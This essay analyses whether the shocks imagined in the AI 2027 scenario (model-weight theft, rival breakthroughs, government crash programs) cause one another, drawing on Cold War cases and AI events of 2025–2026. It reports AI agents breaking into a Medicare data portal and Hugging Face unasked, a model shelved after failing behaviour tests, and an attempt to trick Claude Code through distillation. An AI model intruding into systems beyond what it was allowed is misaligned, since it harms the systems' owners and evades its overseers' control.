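Historians remember 1949–50 and Sputnik because so much followed from them, so these cases can't show how often one shock leads to another. A fairer sample would include shocks regardless of what followed. Four countries tested their first atomic bomb between 1949 and 1964, and only the Soviet test led to an American crash program. Britain and France were American allies, so among the two rivals, the Soviet Union and China, the rate was one in two.

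The same goes for leaks. Theodore Hall, another young physicist at Los Alamos, also passed secrets to the Soviets. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but could hardly prosecute him without revealing that the Americans were reading Soviet messages. The public didn't find out until the 1990s, and the case never caused a political crisis. People who study only the leaks that became scandals will overestimate how often leaks change policy.

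Governments ran the weapons programs in all these cases. On the afternoon of 31 January 1950, an official telegraphed Los Alamos to start work without waiting for the paperwork, and the laboratory did. A president who wanted a crash program in AI would have to pay, persuade or compel private companies, which could take longer and might change what the companies were willing to do. But companies, unlike Los Alamos, can also speed up without a government order.

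The Cold War cases differ most from AI in how soon a thief can use what was stolen. Fuchs was at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, but the Soviets didn't test a bomb until 1949 because they still needed uranium, reactors and factories. A thief with stolen weights and enough chips can start running the model immediately. Fallout also revealed the Soviet test within weeks, whereas an AI breakthrough leaves no airborne evidence for a rival to collect.

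The pace of government is a better guide. After the announcement of the Soviet test, Washington took four months to issue the first order on the hydrogen bomb and almost six to start the crash program, even with McMahon and the Pentagon pushing hard. At that speed, a crash program prompted by the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 would have begun in the second half of July, after OpenBrain had already replaced the stolen model with a better one.

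## Real AI events since 2025, and what forecasters expect

No lab or government seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights, the usual first shock in scenario exercises, since the start of 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted both happened earlier. But Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones, and the US government has reacted to several AI alarms.

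The lack of public reports that a state has stolen model weights is weaker evidence against theft than it looks, because thieves hide what they do and victims often prefer to keep quiet. As a made-up example, if a state had stolen weights in 40 of 100 possible worlds and the public had heard about half of those thefts, the public would have heard nothing in 80 worlds, 20 of which had a secret theft. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimated chance of theft from 40% to 25%.

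### DeepSeek, Stargate and the Genesis Mission

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best released reasoning model on maths and coding, and let anyone download the weights. The next day OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend $500 billion on American datacenters over four years. On a timeline, this looks like a rival breakthrough that set off a huge American effort within a day.

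The $500 billion Stargate datacenter project was probably not a response to R1, because an investment that large takes time to arrange. The news site The Information had reported on a project of that name in March 2024, ten months before R1. American investors also took a week to become frightened of R1. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Stargate wasn't a government crash program either, since companies were to put up the money.

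R1 and Stargate may still share a cause that acted over months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and showed that more computing power could produce better answers. DeepSeek used the same general approach for R1, and the finding made datacenters look like a better investment. That would explain why both came in the same half-year, but the one-day gap was chance.

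President Trump came closer to the language of a crash program on 24 November 2025, when he compared the urgency and ambition of the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in the executive order creating it. He told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI could speed up research, and to show a first result within about nine months. But the order provided no new money, and its purpose was to use AI for science, not to build a stronger AI than China's. Trump mentioned a global race in AI but not R1 or any theft, and the order came ten months after R1, so there is little reason to think R1 triggered it.

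### Copying through outputs

Chinese labs can learn from an American model without breaking into a server. They can send it a very large number of questions and train their own model to give similar answers, which is called distillation. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of use. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this.

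Twenty months later, three American security agencies made the accusation formally in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say these firms have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say copying is the core of how the firms develop AI.

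The agencies describe a well-organised trade in which the firms buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The firms also use "transfer stations", grey-market middlemen who hide where requests come from. When an American company blocks one route, the software switches to another. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

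The agencies say DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its sister model, V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have later versions in mind. Only some of the older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the R1 that startled investors in January 2025, and the list doesn't show how much they contributed.

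Copying also can't fully explain China's progress. According to a two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, the best models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were three to six months behind the leading American ones, at a fraction of the price, and had real innovations in design. The scorecard lists Aschenbrenner's forecast of a lasting American lead from secret algorithms as wrong.

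A rival breakthrough has to be sudden, so a steady lag of three to six months doesn't count as one. Distillation also gives the copier much less than a theft would, because the copier gets only examples of a model's behaviour and still has to train a model on its own chips. Distillation works only on models the copier can access. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, so China has to steal it.

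Copying, catching up and government response did follow one another here, but mildly and very slowly. The agencies mainly advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers is a small act of sabotage that private companies would carry out and their rivals might never notice, which is far short of a government crash program.

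China reacted faster. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported on 18 September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. The trigger is fairly clear, because the warning was about the American response to copying. Martindale also thought American companies might stop direct copying quite easily but would struggle to stop copiers from buying records of other people's conversations.

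### Guarding models before anyone has stolen one

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, three months before the advisory, the White House (2026) made it American policy to protect the country's intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". In a memorandum signed later that week, Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, work more closely with AI companies, and guard the best models and their datacenters against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

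Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the threat of theft could draw the government in even if no theft occurred. The June directives give some support to this, but the government did much less than he expected. The two-year scorecard still found no government AGI project, though it noted that national security agencies were becoming more involved. It left the forecast open because his deadline is 2027 or 2028.

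AI's new capabilities probably did at least as much to prompt the directives. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a short summary of the order, describes the risk as models that can find unknown security flaws, write working attacks and run complex cyber operations with very little human help. These capabilities are the common cause discussed earlier.

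Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the directives as a turn towards a more "custodial" policy after the administration had given companies a fairly free hand. They also aim to speed up the government's use of AI, so an official could use them to justify either caution or haste. A future crash program could start from the partnerships that the memorandum calls for.

### Autumn 2026

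The AI events that most influenced Washington in 2026 were accidents. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). In July AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI traced the attack to a combination of its own models, one of them not yet released.

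The two cases are relevant to a weak step in *AI 2027*, where officials learn of a theft almost at once. Hugging Face's co-founder suspected a leading lab because the attacking agent was so sophisticated, and OpenAI confirmed it was responsible within about a week of Hugging Face's first public account. The Australians waited about three months. Neither case involved stolen weights, and in both the company responsible could check its own records, while a victim of Chinese spies couldn't check the spies' records.

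Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had fallen short in tests of whether it behaves as intended. Companies in the scenarios hardly ever hold back while a rival is close behind, but OpenAI did so with Chinese labs only months behind and strong American competitors closer still. However, a company that delays a release can keep using the model internally, and internal use drives the race in *AI 2027*.

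The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

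The rogue agents' role in prompting the accord is the best-documented case that autumn of one event triggering another. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, and its terms are consistent with that account. The companies promised to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", a promise that would make little sense without the earlier break-ins.

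*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes other pressures. In a poll earlier that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down. Communities across the country were fighting new datacenters, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The break-ins explain what is in the accord, but its timing may have had more to do with the election.

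Two other events that week show how dates can mislead about causes. While OpenAI's chief executive was giving a speech on 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. The story resembles the October memo in *AI 2027*, which leads to a committee that oversees OpenBrain. But the White House had already invited the executives to lunch, so the report can't have caused the accord. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported a day earlier, probably shares a cause with the accord, which is that AI agents had become able and inclined to do things nobody had asked for.

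On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Trump had said at the accord's signing that he would soon name an official to lead AI policy, so the accord and the task force are better seen as two parts of one plan than as cause and effect.

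Despite their names, the accord and the task force don't appear to be the start of a crash program. A crash program needs exceptional money, powers or secrecy, and Associated Press reported none of these. An intelligence chief leads the task force, and its job is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World". But it is also to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, which governments don't usually do in secret weapons projects. The accord is voluntary, and Trump posted it online. At the signing he also repeated his support for building datacenters quickly, but the companies pay for those.

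AI-assisted attacks by criminals and spies were rising at the same time. CyberScoop (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency published this in late November, too late to have influenced the accord. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already cited growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, so the rise is partly an older trend.

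The copying campaigns also depend on illicit access. The same middlemen may be selling it to both Chinese labs and hackers, in which case closing that grey market would reduce both problems. This is only a guess, since the British agency didn't say who the sellers were.

| Date | Apparent link | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1, then Stargate | Coincidence of dates, perhaps a shared cause over months |
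| June 2026 | Fear of theft, then orders to guard models | Shared cause in AI's hacking ability, with the threat of theft as a trigger |
| September 2026 | American accusations of copying, then Chinese warnings | Documented trigger |
| September 2026 | Rogue agents, then the accord | Documented trigger, with the election as another motive |
| 28–29 September 2026 | Shelved model, then the accord | Shared cause |
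| 29 September 2026 | *New York Times* report, then the accord | Coincidence |
| 29 September–4 October 2026 | Accord, then the task force | Two parts of one plan |
| Autumn 2026 | Rogue agents and more AI-assisted attacks | Shared cause |

Each documented trigger links only one event to the next, and no documented chain has led from a leak to a rival's gain to a crash program. The record covers only two years, so if such a chain happens once in 50 or 80 years, as in the illustrative figures used earlier, we would not expect to have seen one yet.

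### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* made measurable predictions about 2025, which two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, later checked. They estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%, but the results varied considerably by area. Coding advanced more slowly than predicted. The scenario had the best model solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software engineering, by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.

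The grade depends on how they averaged. When they averaged over categories of prediction, progress was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, but when they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures. For the length of coding task that a model can complete, they also had to decide which prediction to grade. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their own model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

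None of this tests the shocks. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, so nobody can grade that step yet. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, has a "Not Yet Testable" category for such cases. It uses AI agents to collect evidence on each prediction, and a person approves each change of grade.

By the story's timeline, however, China's crash program should already have begun, with the state starting to centralise AI research in mid-2026. The American agencies' September 2026 account instead describes six separate companies, each copying for its own models, with the government probably aware of it. This counts a little against the scenario, but DeepCent's companies merge only over the following year, and a state could hide the early stages. The story's prediction of the gap between the two countries has held up better. It has DeepCent about six months behind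 in mid-2026, and the scorecard's estimate for real Chinese models was three to six months behind.

A theft next February wouldn't confirm the rest of the scenario. Its claims about the White House, the retaliation and Taiwan would still need checking one at a time.

### Forecasts for 2027

By November, Lifland and colleagues no longer thought their scenario's timeline was too fast. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work better than top experts will arrive before 2028.

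The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways to work out what the estimate implied.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
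| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Extend people's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date is a median, and it moves later if the runs also have to match the smaller speed-up of May 2026. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on data from or about Anthropic. If METR has misjudged the company, most of the estimates in the table would shift together.

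These forecasts about AI research are also relevant to the shocks. Anyone who accepts the common-cause account and expects AI to improve very fast in 2027 should raise their estimate that the shocks will arrive together that year. In the earlier common-cause example, which used invented numbers, all three shocks happened in 6.4% of the years when AI improved unusually fast and in only 1.3% of years overall.

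Lifland and colleagues also think that if American labs train such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the weights too. China might not do so, however, and even a theft would not determine how the American government responds.

Published odds on the shocks themselves are harder to compare. In the Berkeley poll that Dean reported, 78% of respondents expected a state to steal an American lab's best weights before 2030. Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 but gave no percentage in that forecast. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Multiplying these forecasts together would mix different deadlines and assumptions.

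Separate forecasts for each event don't show how the events are linked. Suppose forecasters gave a theft before 2028 a 40% chance and an American crash program before 2028 a 30% chance. The chance of both could be anything from zero to 30%, and would be 12% if the two were independent. Forecasters should therefore also be asked for the chance of both. An answer of 25% would imply a strong link, and an answer of 5% would imply that a crash program is less likely if a theft happens. To show whether they think a theft would trigger a crash program or that both would have a common cause, forecasters would also need to say how likely the program would be if somebody prevented the theft.

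### Do scenarios shape the reactions they predict?

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," referring to Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*. Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. In the exchange as quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique of the scenario, Vance said that he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if the United States stopped.

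OpenBrain's leaders use this argument in the story to keep Agent-4 running, but Vance probably didn't get it there. He was already sceptical of slowing down in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* was published, when he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The fear that a rival won't stop is also much older than AI, as Nitze's reasoning in 1950 shows. If the scenario changed anything, it may have made him take the question of a pause more seriously, since he answered with doubt rather than a refusal.

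A scenario could make its own predictions come true. If it leads officials to expect a crash program in Beijing, they might start their own first, which would give Beijing a reason to follow. Even though the scenario had predicted the race correctly, that would be little evidence that the race was likely without it.

*AI 2027* could also make its own predictions fail. If American officials read about the theft of Agent-2 and tighten security, China may not get the weights in 2027, and the forecast will look wrong because people believed it. The June directives came after two years of public warnings about theft, though there is no public evidence that any official wrote them with a scenario in mind. A grader who finds no theft next year won't be able to tell whether the danger was exaggerated or the warning worked. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, would welcome a successful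 warning, since it wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

AI 2027 may have influenced China differently. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes an article that appeared less than a day after the scenario did, first on the messaging platform WeChat and then on two large news sites. The headline mentioned a doomsday timeline, but the plot summary left out everything about China. People who read only that article learned that AI might take over the world, but not that the scenario has their own government stealing it. Chinese officials can read the original, and some surely have.

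Historians can use memos, diaries and committee records to work out which of Truman's advisers had heard about Fuchs, but the comparable evidence for officials in 2025 and 2026 is a podcast interview.
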